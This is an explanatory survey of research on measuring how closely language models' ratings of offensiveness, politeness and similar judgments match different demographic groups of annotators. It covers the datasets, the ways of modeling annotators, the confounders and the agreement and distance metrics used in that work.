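# Measuring which demographic groups a language model's outputs align with

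## What it means for a model to agree with a group

People disagree about whether a comment is offensive, an email is polite or a policy is right. When a language model answers such a question, its answer is closer to some people's answers than to others', and a growing body of research tries to measure whose. Researchers collect answers from people whose gender, age, race, education or country they know, give a model the same questions, and calculate how close its answers are to each group's. Group alignment is this closeness, always under a stated measure. Saying that a model "agrees" with a group is shorthand for group alignment and does not imply that the model has opinions.

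A social-media user asked whether growing American support for abortion, same-sex marriage and "even theft" changes God's law at all. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, collected ratings of this comment and some 4,500 others in English from 4,309 annotators (people who label or rate texts for a dataset) in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. The annotators' combined label for the comment was "offensive" in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian cultural sphere, and "not offensive" in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries).

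Whichever label a model gives this comment, it will match four regions and contradict the other four. A middling rating would also align more closely with some annotators than others, since it would be closest to those who gave middling ratings themselves. This example is extreme. Davani and colleagues chose it to show disagreement at its highest, and a comment could have as few as three raters per region, so two people could determine the label attributed to a whole region.

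### Disagreement as information

Many datasets can't be used to measure whom a model agrees with, because they keep only the label that most annotators chose for each text and discard the rest. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured how much disagreement is lost this way in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7 percent of the posts in the training portion.

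HateXplain can be used to check whether outvoted annotators had misread the post, because annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues took the posts that split annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive" and compared the highlights pair by pair. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2 percent shared at least half of the words that either had marked, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same whether the two annotators disagreed on the label (0.586) or agreed (0.568). This pattern is more likely to come from different thresholds for what counts as hate speech than from careless reading. But HateXplain contains no information about who the annotators were, so the thresholds might differ between demographic groups or only between individuals, in which case the disagreement would be genuine but have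 little to do with demographics.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 annotators about their demographics and had them rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race, and each comment got 8.7 ratings on average. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, while men's and women's ratings did not differ detectably. Race therefore gives some information about how a person will rate a comment, but the gap is too small to account for much of the disagreement among annotators.

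*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes a moderation system, warned that majority voting can limit minority perspectives in the data. It cited Waseem's 2016 finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech.

The matter has become more pressing because language models now do annotators' work. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) had two small commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, label comments from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. In three of the five, the models' labels matched the annotators' consensus more closely than individual annotators did. That is a good result if the goal is to reproduce the consensus, but it doesn't show whose judgments the consensus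 contains.

Companies also use models to decide what stays online. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI systems would take over more of its content enforcement from outside vendors, while people would keep making the highest-risk decisions. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reported a plan to pass 90 percent for some formats by the end of the year. When groups of annotators would disagree about whether to remove a post, the model's threshold now determines the outcome.

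### Two ways of reading a model's answer

A group's answers to one item form a label distribution, the share of the group that chose each possible label. If two of three annotators choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the distribution is 0.67 for hate speech, 0.33 for offensive and 0 for normal. A reference group is the set of annotators or survey respondents who share a demographic attribute and whose answers researchers compare with the model's.

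Researchers can look for a model's agreement with a group in the text it produces or in the probabilities it assigns. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure then picks one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that the text is one draw, so the same prompt may yield different text next time, while the probabilities cover everything the model could have produced at that point.

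Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, work out a model's ratings from its next-token probabilities. Their prompt presents a text with five ratings lettered A to E and ends so that the next token should be one of the letters. They rescale the probabilities of the five letters to add up to one, which gives the model a label distribution in the same form as a group's. Alipour and colleagues use the model's written answer instead. They told the models to begin with one of the valid options and then explain it, and a program extracted the option. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose providers often reveal only the most probable tokens. But each written answer yields a single label, so researchers must sample many times to get a distribution.

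A model's most probable answer letter can differ from the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 414 survey questions about public issues, using instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions after learning to predict text. The two differed on 66.2 percent of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals caused some of the mismatches, because a model can assign the highest probability to B and then write that it has no opinion. The prompt caused some of the others. When it included a sample question with the answer C, the largest Llama model's most probable letter was C about 85 percent of the time.

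Those models are now about three years old, and the rate fell steeply with size, so it may be much lower today. But the method of reading a model's answer still matters. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested eight ways of getting closed-ended answers from ten newer models, which had to predict how particular people answered political surveys. On a 2017 German election survey, forcing the model to write one of the valid options scored 0.24 higher than reading first-token probabilities, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Asking the model to state a probability for each option gave the best match to the distributions of whole groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of the field, accordingly warn against treating token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages as interchangeable.

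The order of the options also affects a model's answers. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) describes tests on questions from the American Community Survey in which many models' answer distributions became more even when researchers randomized the order. Some of the models' apparent preference for particular answers was therefore a tendency to pick a certain letter or position.

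A more basic problem underlies these practical ones. A group's label distribution counts the people who chose each label, while a model's distribution gives the probability that it will produce each answer letter next. Comparing them treats spread in the model's probabilities as if it were disagreement among people. This is a reasonable convention, but under it, a model whose probabilities are spread out because the prompt is confusing will look the same as one that reproduces a real division of opinion.

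### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The subject here is default alignment, meaning which group's answers a model matches when the prompt doesn't specify whose view to take. People often confuse this with three related questions.

Researchers use demographic prompting to test whether a model can imitate a group on request. They tell the model to answer as a person with given attributes, such as a Black woman or a man with a graduate degree. A model could match one group by default and still imitate another well when prompted. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a prompt could also change a model's answers a great deal without bringing them closer to the intended group's. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore score the prompted and unprompted answers against the same group's ratings. In their results, larger instruction-tuned models came closer to annotators in general, but size made no difference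 to how much closer a demographic profile brought a model.

Imitation is still useful for studying default alignment because researchers know which group the model is meant to match. If they tell a model to judge as an older annotator and their measure ranks older annotators as the closest group, that is some reason to trust the measure when the prompt names no group. If a different group ranks closest, either the measure or the imitation has failed, and researchers need further tests to tell which.

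A close match to a group's ratings also does not mean that the model serves the group's members well. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays a *Guardian* report in which Meta employees said that the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Both statements could be true, since an average can improve while speakers of some languages get worse decisions. Checking this would require counting wrongful removals and failed appeals for the people affected, which offensiveness ratings do not measure. A group's members also want different things. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), which presents a method for predicting individual annotators' ratings, cautions that opinions within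 a demographic group are not monolithic.

Whether a model ought to match any group is a moral and political question, and researchers disagree about it. Davani and colleagues decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's. They add that moderation policy need not differ for a group just because it calls more content offensive. *When the Majority is Wrong* gives more weight to the people a text is about. Its method flags texts on which those people probably disagree with the majority, either as possible labeling errors or as cases for human review. Muhumuza and colleagues also want members of targeted communities among the annotators, though they worry about the harm of exposing people to abuse aimed at them. Measuring default alignment cannot settle this disagreement, but people on either side can use the measurement to see how far a given model is from what they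 want.

### The three steps of a study, and how each can fail

Studies of default alignment differ considerably in detail, but all represent each group, score how close the model is to it, and compare the scores.

Representing a group usually means pooling its members' answers, but the members may have little in common. In Davani and colleagues' data, North American annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than with annotators elsewhere (0.14 against 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Members of narrower groups may be more alike, but such groups soon have too few people, which is why Occhipinti and colleagues never combine more than two attributes. Broad groups can also hide a model's errors, as Wu and Bodhwani show with an example. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another equally large group favor option A, a model that swaps the two shares is badly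 wrong about both groups but still correctly predicts 50 percent for the whole population.

Any such score can reflect things other than agreement. Occhipinti and colleagues note that a model with spread-out probabilities tends to score better against a group whose ratings are also spread out, even if it doesn't capture that group's judgments any better. The number of raters also affects the score. Two annotators can give at most two different ratings on a five-point scale, while twenty may use all five, so one group can seem closer to a model partly because more of its members took part.

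A model may agree more with one group than another because the groups differ in ways other than demographics. Alipour and colleagues single out three such differences. One group may have rated harder texts, on which everyone agrees less. It may include a few prolific annotators who call most things offensive, as models trained to discourage offensive content also tend to do. Or its members may agree more with one another, which makes them easier to match. Such differences help explain why published findings conflict. Alipour and colleagues cite one study that found models closest to White and female annotators in Pei and Jurgens's data, another that found no such closeness to women in the same data, and a third that found models closest to Asian Americans in different data.

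Even if researchers assigned annotators to groups at random, one group would still come out closest to the model. So ranking first means little without a null test, which compares the results with those expected if group membership made no difference. The simplest way to run one is to shuffle the demographic labels among the annotators many times, recalculate the scores each time, and count how often the gap between groups is at least as large as the real one.

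## Ways to represent annotators and groups

The simplest way to represent a group is with a single number for a whole dataset. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, calculated how often groups of annotators labeled Wikipedia comments as personal attacks. Among comments that both groups had labeled, native English speakers chose that label 19.95 percent of the time and non-native speakers 14.40 percent. A rate like this needs little data, because every label counts toward it. But it leaves out which comments each group labeled as attacks, so a model could match the native speakers' rate while flagging different comments.

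### Averages and distributions

Recording a majority label or a mean rating for each text fixes this, provided that some members of the group rated every text. But a majority label discards the minority's answers, and a mean doesn't show how far people disagreed. If half of a group rates a comment 1 and the other half rates it 5, a model that answers 3 will match the group's mean exactly, even though nobody in the group gave that rating.

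Means also get noisier as groups get smaller, which makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. Pei and Jurgens took their comments from Ruddit, an older dataset with an offensiveness score for each comment. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the older scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and for Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens inferred that the original annotators were probably mostly White. That may be right, but a sample that matches the US population contains far more White people, so their averages are less noisy and would correlate better with almost any sensible measure of offensiveness. Drawing equal numbers of raters from each group would show how much of the difference remains.

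A full label distribution for each text preserves disagreement among raters, but it takes many more of them. Even with 25 raters per text, the estimated share who choose a label has a standard error of 10 percentage points when the true share is 50 percent. Distributions also leave out which person gave which rating. Suppose half of one group rates every text 1 and the other half rates every text 5, while each member of a second group rates a random half of the texts 1 and the rest 5. The two groups' distributions would look the same, although only the first group contains two stable camps.

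### Narrower groups have fewer people

Researchers can define groups by one attribute, such as gender, or by an intersection, such as gender and race. Intersections make sense if the effect of one attribute depends on another, but the number of people in each group falls quickly as attributes are added. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports 177 combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education among the 262 people who rated offensiveness for Pei and Jurgens, or about one and a half people per combination. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,500 comments, so a typical combination has ratings for only about 5 percent of the comments.

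When every annotator rates every item, each group's label distributions cover the whole dataset, but they may still reflect only a few people. In DICES-350, each rater judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. After unreliable raters were excluded, 104 remained, and only two of them were White millennials.

### Learning a vector for each annotator

Researchers can also start from individuals and look for groups afterwards. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how a particular annotator would label a text. They gave each annotator two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the annotator inside the model.

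The first, the annotator embedding, is a separate vector for each person. It has no meaning at the start, and training adjusts it to improve predictions of that person's labels. The second, the annotation embedding, comes from the labels the person has given. Each possible label has its own learned vector, and the annotation embedding is the average of the vectors for the person's labels on the training texts. During training, the average leaves out the text whose label the model is predicting, so that the answer doesn't leak into the input. If an annotator uses label 1 in a share p₁ of cases, label 2 in a share p₂ and so on, the result is

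annotation embedding = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + pₘEₘ

where E₁ to Eₘ are the label vectors.

The model then computes a weight for each embedding that depends on the text. It multiplies a vector for the text and the person's embedding by learned matrices, and the dot product of the results is the weight. A person's habits can therefore matter more for some texts than for others. Finally, the model adds the weighted embedding to the vector of a special marker at the start of the text and uses that vector to predict the label.

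These embeddings work well for annotators whose labels are in the training data. On a dataset of 1,481 annotators who rated the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, adding both embeddings raised the accuracy of a small BERT model from 47.1 to 64.6 percent. For annotators absent from the training data, adding them lowered accuracy from 43.9 to 37.9 percent. On four other datasets with many annotators, the embeddings made little difference for new people. So the method needs labels from each person it represents.

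Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several types of model that predict individual annotators and found that the models generally did better on annotators who tend to agree with others. A low error for a group may therefore mean only that its members tend to agree with other annotators.

### Looking for demographics in the clusters

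Deng and colleagues asked whether annotators with similar embeddings were also demographically similar. They clustered the annotation embeddings from the sentiment data using k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centers. They chose five clusters by looking at a plot, then listed the most prevalent demographic features in each. One cluster's list included suburban, male, aged 70 to 79 and somewhat conservative. Another's included rural, nonbinary, over 100 years old and less than a high school education. They concluded that the embeddings can be grounded in demographic features, though they noted that no one person necessarily has all the features in a list.

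The second list is suspicious, and the counting method probably explains it. The method divides each feature's count in a cluster by its count among all annotators, so that common features don't dominate. The "most prevalent" age in a cluster is therefore the age group with the largest share of its members there. If only one annotator was over 100, that person's cluster would contain the entire age group, and "over 100" would almost certainly top that cluster's list. A null test would show how often lists like these arise by chance.

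The clusters also represent something narrower than a shared point of view. The formula above depends only on how often a person uses each label, so two people who use the labels with the same frequencies have the same annotation embedding, even if they call opposite texts positive. Deng and colleagues found that annotators who often chose "somewhat positive" also tended to choose "somewhat negative", so the clusters may partly separate people who avoid the ends of the scale from people who favor them.

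Other attempts to match clusters with demographics have had mixed results. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes a method that forms clusters entirely from how people annotate, then uses demographic and other information to identify whose view each cluster might represent. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clustered annotators who labeled English tweets for sexism and found no significant association between the clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The annotators included 174 men and 174 women, and every cluster was split nearly evenly between the two. The tests examined one attribute at a time, so they could have missed effects of combined attributes. Researchers can also build vectors from a language model's uncertainty about the labels people chose, but they would still need to test whether the resulting clusters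 correspond to demographic groups.

### Building demographics into the model

Deng and colleagues' embeddings contain no demographic information. Xu and colleagues add it in DEM-MoE, a mixture of experts. This type of network is made up of smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them to process each input.

DEM-MoE joins an encoding of the text, an embedding of the annotator, and embeddings of the annotator's demographic attributes into one vector. A small component called a gate turns this vector into a probability for each expert. The model keeps the two or three experts with the highest probabilities, runs the vector through each, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. A final layer converts the sum into a predicted rating.

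Xu and colleagues use as many experts as there are demographic groups, but don't assign an expert to each group. The gate learns where to send each input, and extra terms in the training objective push the experts to differ from one another and prevent a few of them from handling all the inputs. Because the input includes the text, one person's ratings can pass through different experts for different texts. On politeness ratings, race had the largest effect on which experts the gate selected.

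Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models on five datasets, measuring the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on a large dataset of toxic comments. It also did well on Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings, except in the breakdown by race. On the safety ratings in DICES-350, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

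These results show that the architecture is useful, but it is harder to tell how much demographics contribute. Xu and colleagues kept the training and test texts separate, but many annotators appeared in both sets (92 percent for offensiveness and 40 percent for toxicity). A model trained on a person's ratings can learn that person's habits through the annotator embedding. The toxicity result is better evidence that demographics help, since most of the annotators were new, though the gain could still come from other parts of the design. Training the same network with shuffled demographics would separate the two explanations.

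### How much do demographics explain?

Pei and Jurgens found many group differences in POPQUORN, which includes their offensiveness ratings. Annotators aged 60 to 64 rated the same comments about 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest adults did. In a separate task, 506 people rated the politeness of emails from 1 to 5. People with a college or graduate degree gave ratings about 0.14 points lower than people with only a high school education, but offensiveness ratings did not differ in this way.

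Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive, and the emails as more polite, than White annotators did. This could reflect real differences in how the two groups judge offensiveness and politeness. It could also be partly because Black annotators were more likely to choose high ratings on a five-point scale, whatever it measured.

The statistical evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. Pei and Jurgens's regression accounted for how offensive each comment was, but not for how harshly each annotator rated. Each person rated about 50 comments, so the regression treated all of a harsh annotator's ratings as separate evidence about that person's group. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed the offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each annotator and each comment, and found no clear effect of any demographic attribute on its own. The method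 pulls small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it may have hidden a modest real gap. The reanalysis also found that hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', which suggests that a group difference can be real for some texts and absent for others.

Even if the group averages differ, they may reveal little about individuals. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In a dataset of tweets about Brexit that Deng and colleagues examined, three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people labeled a tweet declaring that Islam has no place in Europe. One of the Muslim annotators called it hateful, as did two of the other three. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but it would be a mistake to guess any of their answers from the group they belonged to.

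*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) tested whether demographics help predict individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 US annotators. The baseline model had a shared text encoder and a separate final layer for each annotator. A second model added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group, for one attribute at a time. A third had the same layers but assigned people to groups at random, to show whether any improvement came from demographics or only from the extra parameters.

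The three versions performed almost identically. For women's labels, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here from 0 to 100) was 62.23 for the baseline, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. For men's labels, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant.

There are two good objections to this experiment. The baseline already had a layer for each annotator, so the group layers could help only by adding something that a person's own labels hadn't revealed. And single attributes may be too coarse. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, dealt with both. They combined five datasets of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment ratings, with 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people, all in the United States. They then fine-tuned Llama 3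 8B to predict each person's rating from one of four inputs:

- the text alone
- the text and the person's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an arbitrary number identifying the person
- the text, the attributes and the number

They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds. When the texts were new but the people were familiar, the attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. The identifying number improved predictions much more, and adding the attributes to it didn't help substantially. When both the texts and the people were new, the attributes gave almost no advantage over the text alone. This second test matters most, because a demographic profile should be most useful when nothing else is known about a person. Liu and colleagues had proposed using group membership in this way, as a starting estimate for annotators with few labels.

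To find out why attributes helped with annotators the model had already seen, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data with those whose combination was common. The gains were largest for unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for common ones. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her, so the model can learn how she rates texts without learning anything about Hispanic women as a group.

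This makes some more optimistic findings hard to interpret. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used up to eight attributes at once, including politics and religion. Their method learns a vector from each person's full profile, pulling together the vectors of people who gave a text the same label and pushing apart those of people who disagreed. On hate speech, it reached an F1 score of 0.725, against 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. They reasonably argue that the 2023 experiment failed because a separate layer can't learn much from about 20 labels per person. But most of their test annotators were also in the training data, and a detailed profile is more likely to be unique to one person. Without a test on new people, we can't tell whether the method represents groups better or just identifies individuals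 better.

The 2025 study doesn't rule out that demographics are useful, because its datasets had between 104 and 1,481 annotators each, which may be too few for a model to learn small effects. The effects may also be larger when texts concern the annotators' own group. The 2023 study cites earlier work in which LGBTQ annotators rated homophobic content as more toxic than other people did. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, finds less consistent effects on tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

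A rough calculation shows how POPQUORN's group differences can coexist with these failures to predict individuals. Xu and colleagues report that the offensiveness ratings for a comment have an average standard deviation of 0.91. If two equally large groups differed by an average of 0.29 points, as Black and White annotators did, group membership would account for only 2 to 3 percent of the variance. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* cites a higher but still modest share of about 8 percent for the effect of demographic attributes on sexism labels.

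A gap of that size is almost useless for predicting one person's rating, but it can still be measurable between groups because averaging over many people partly cancels out individual differences. Default alignment compares a model with group averages or distributions, so it doesn't require demographics to predict individual ratings. But a model that is closer to Black annotators' average than to White annotators' will still disagree with many Black annotators and agree with many White ones.

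### When is a group distinct enough to align with?

A score for alignment with a group is most informative when the group's members agree with one another and disagree with outsiders. A model can match the average of a divided group without matching many of the people in it. If members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, a model that is close to the group will also be close to everyone else.

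Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to check. They measure agreement between pairs of raters within a group, using Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between pairs made up of one member and one outsider, using a similar statistic. They then divide the first by the second:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

A value of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as with outsiders. A value above 1 means they agree more with one another, so the group has something like a shared perspective. A value below 1 means they agree more with outsiders.

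They check each value with a null test that shuffles the raters' demographic profiles. Each rater's labels stay together during the shuffle, so one harsh rater still counts as one person. Because some of the many groups they test will look unusual by chance, they also report which results remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

In DICES-350, the index was 1.07 for men, 0.92 for women and 0.91 for White raters, and none of these values differed significantly from chance. When Prabhakaran and colleagues divided the White raters by gender, the index was 1.26 for men and 0.75 for women. The White men judged conversations safe rather than unsafe by nearly three to one, which helps explain why they agreed with one another. A model that matched the average of all White raters would therefore match a mixture of a fairly cohesive group and a divided one. There were only nine White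 men, but their result remained significant after the correction, while the result for White women did not.

The index can mislead if researchers report it without the two levels of agreement it compares. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed the offensiveness ratings that Davani and colleagues collected in 21 countries. Raters over 50 from the Sinosphere had one of the highest index values, 2.2, but agreement among them was only 0.137. The ratio was high mainly because their agreement with outsiders was even lower, at 0.061. They differed from other raters but did not agree much with each other, so a model could be close to their average and still disagree with most of them.

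In the same data, the index was 1.02 for women and 0.98 for men. Values this close to 1 don't rule out a small difference between women's and men's average ratings. But if a model's ratings of these comments were closer to women's than to men's, the finding would depend on a difference much smaller than the disagreements among women.

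## Scoring how close a model is to a group

Once researchers have represented a group by its labels, average ratings or label distributions, they need a formula to score how close a model is to that group. Each formula counts some differences and leaves out others, so the choice of formula can determine which group scores as closest.

Occhipinti and colleagues give a useful example from Pei and Jurgens's data. A Reddit user hopes that courts will strike down certain laws and that men will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Llama 70B, with no demographic profile in its prompt, gave each rating a probability:

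| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (number) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women (number) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 70B (probability) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The men's and the women's ratings both average 2.5 (0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the model's average is 3.47. By this measure, the model is equally close to both groups, even though the men all chose 2 or 3 and the women's ratings spanned the whole scale.

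### Comparing single labels

The simplest measure is the exact-match rate:

exact-match rate = number of matching labels / number of labels compared

Alipour and colleagues applied the exact-match rate to individual annotators' ratings, about 60 percent of which matched the model's. They note that it leaves out the direction and size of any difference, so a miss by one point counts the same as a miss by four. In the example, the model's most probable rating is 4, which nobody gave, so its exact-match rate is 0 for both men and women. Occhipinti and colleagues use a version for groups, mode accuracy, which counts a match only when the model's most probable rating is also the group's most common one.

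Exact matching can also flatter a model when one label is rare. If a group calls 5 of 100 comments hateful, a model that never uses that label still matches the group 95 percent of the time. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, list the F1 score among the usual alternatives. It combines precision, the share of the comments the model calls hateful that the group also calls hateful, with recall, the share of the group's hateful comments that the model finds:

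F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that never uses the label has a recall of 0 and therefore an F1 of 0. When there are several labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each and take the average.

F1 scores are hard to compare between groups that use a label at different rates. Suppose a model calls every comment a personal attack. Its recall is 1, and its precision is the group's own rate of choosing that label. In Liu and colleagues' Wikipedia data, native English speakers chose it more often than non-native speakers. The model's F1 would therefore be 0.33 for native speakers and 0.25 for non-native speakers, even though it doesn't distinguish between comments.

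### Comparing ratings across many texts

Pearson correlation measures whether a model's ratings rise and fall with a group's from one text to the next:

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²]

Here mᵢ is the model's rating of text i, gᵢ is the group's average rating of it, and m̄ and ḡ are the averages over all texts. The result is 1 if the model's ratings, plotted against the group's, lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Alipour and colleagues calculated this score separately for each demographic group.

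Correlation suits ordered ratings, but it ignores a constant shift because the formula subtracts each side's average. A model that rates every comment one point higher than a group does has a correlation of 1 with that group. This is a serious problem when groups differ in strictness, as Black and White annotators did in Pei and Jurgens's data, because correlation can't show which group's average rating is closer to the model's.

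Weighted Cohen's kappa does count a shift. It compares the observed disagreement between two sets of ratings with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

K is the number of points on the scale. Oᵢⱼ is the share of texts that the model rated i and the annotator rated j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated but each rating kept its overall frequency. The weights w are greater for larger misses. On a five-point scale, a miss by four points has 16 times the weight of a miss by one. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) used this version for toxicity, sentiment, politeness and offensiveness, but not for emotion labels, which have no natural order. Like correlation, kappa runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for agreement no better than chance.

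With these squared weights, kappa can be rewritten in a way that makes the penalty for a shift visible:

κ = 2 × covariance / [model's variance + annotator's variance + (difference in means)²]

If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the model is always exactly one point higher, kappa is 2/3, while the correlation is 1.

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, two groups can match a model equally often and still have very different kappas. Suppose a model and a group agree on 90 percent of texts that have only two possible labels. If both use each label half the time, kappa is 0.80. If both use one label 90 percent of the time, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, and kappa falls to 0.44.

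### Comparing distributions

To find out whether a model reproduces the disagreement within a group, researchers compare the model's label distribution, p, with the group's, q. The most direct comparison is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between labels for the model's distribution to match the group's. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

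Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise of a person who expects answers to follow distribution q but sees answers that follow distribution p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q usually changes it.

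KL divergence works badly with small groups because KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if the model gives any probability to a rating that nobody in the group chose. This happens for both groups in the example, because the model gives 0.52 to a rating of 4, which nobody in either group chose. The problem is much smaller in a large survey. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) averaged KL(model ‖ population) over 25 US census questions that about 3.2 million people had answered. They chose KL because most of those questions have unordered answers.

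Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between p and q is the same in either order, and with base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1. Many researchers take its square root, the JS distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) preferred this distance to KL because it is symmetric and bounded. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) subtracted the distance from 1 to get a similarity for each survey question, then averaged over questions.

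"JSD" can stand for either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, so readers need to know which one a study reports. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses it for the distance and notes that the divergence is more common. A divergence of 0.25 is a distance of 0.5, so mistaking a distance for a divergence can make a model look further from a group than it is.

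Any of these numbers also needs a benchmark. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found a JS divergence of 0.39 between human labels and labels from a combination of models for its detailed categories. A randomized baseline differed from the human labels by 0.69. Human labels differed from other human labels by 0.35 on average, so the models' labels were nearly as close to human labels as those were to each other.

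### Earth mover's distance

Total variation, KL and JS all ignore the order of the labels. If everyone in a group rates a comment 1, a model certain of 2 gets the same score as one certain of 5. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects KL and JS for agree–disagree scales because moving from "strongly agree" to "agree" is a smaller change than moving to "strongly disagree".

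Earth mover's distance (EMD), also called Wasserstein distance, counts how far the probability has to move. Picture each distribution as piles of earth placed along the scale. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving all the earth by one point counts as 1. On an ordered scale, this comes down to a simple sum:

EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|

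Here k is the number of points on the scale. P₁ is the model's probability of the lowest rating, P₂ its probability of one of the two lowest ratings, and so on, and the Qs are the same for the group. The largest possible distance is k − 1, when all of one distribution sits at one end of the scale and all of the other sits at the opposite end. Dividing by that maximum gives a similarity from 0 to 1:

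similarity = 1 − EMD / (k − 1)

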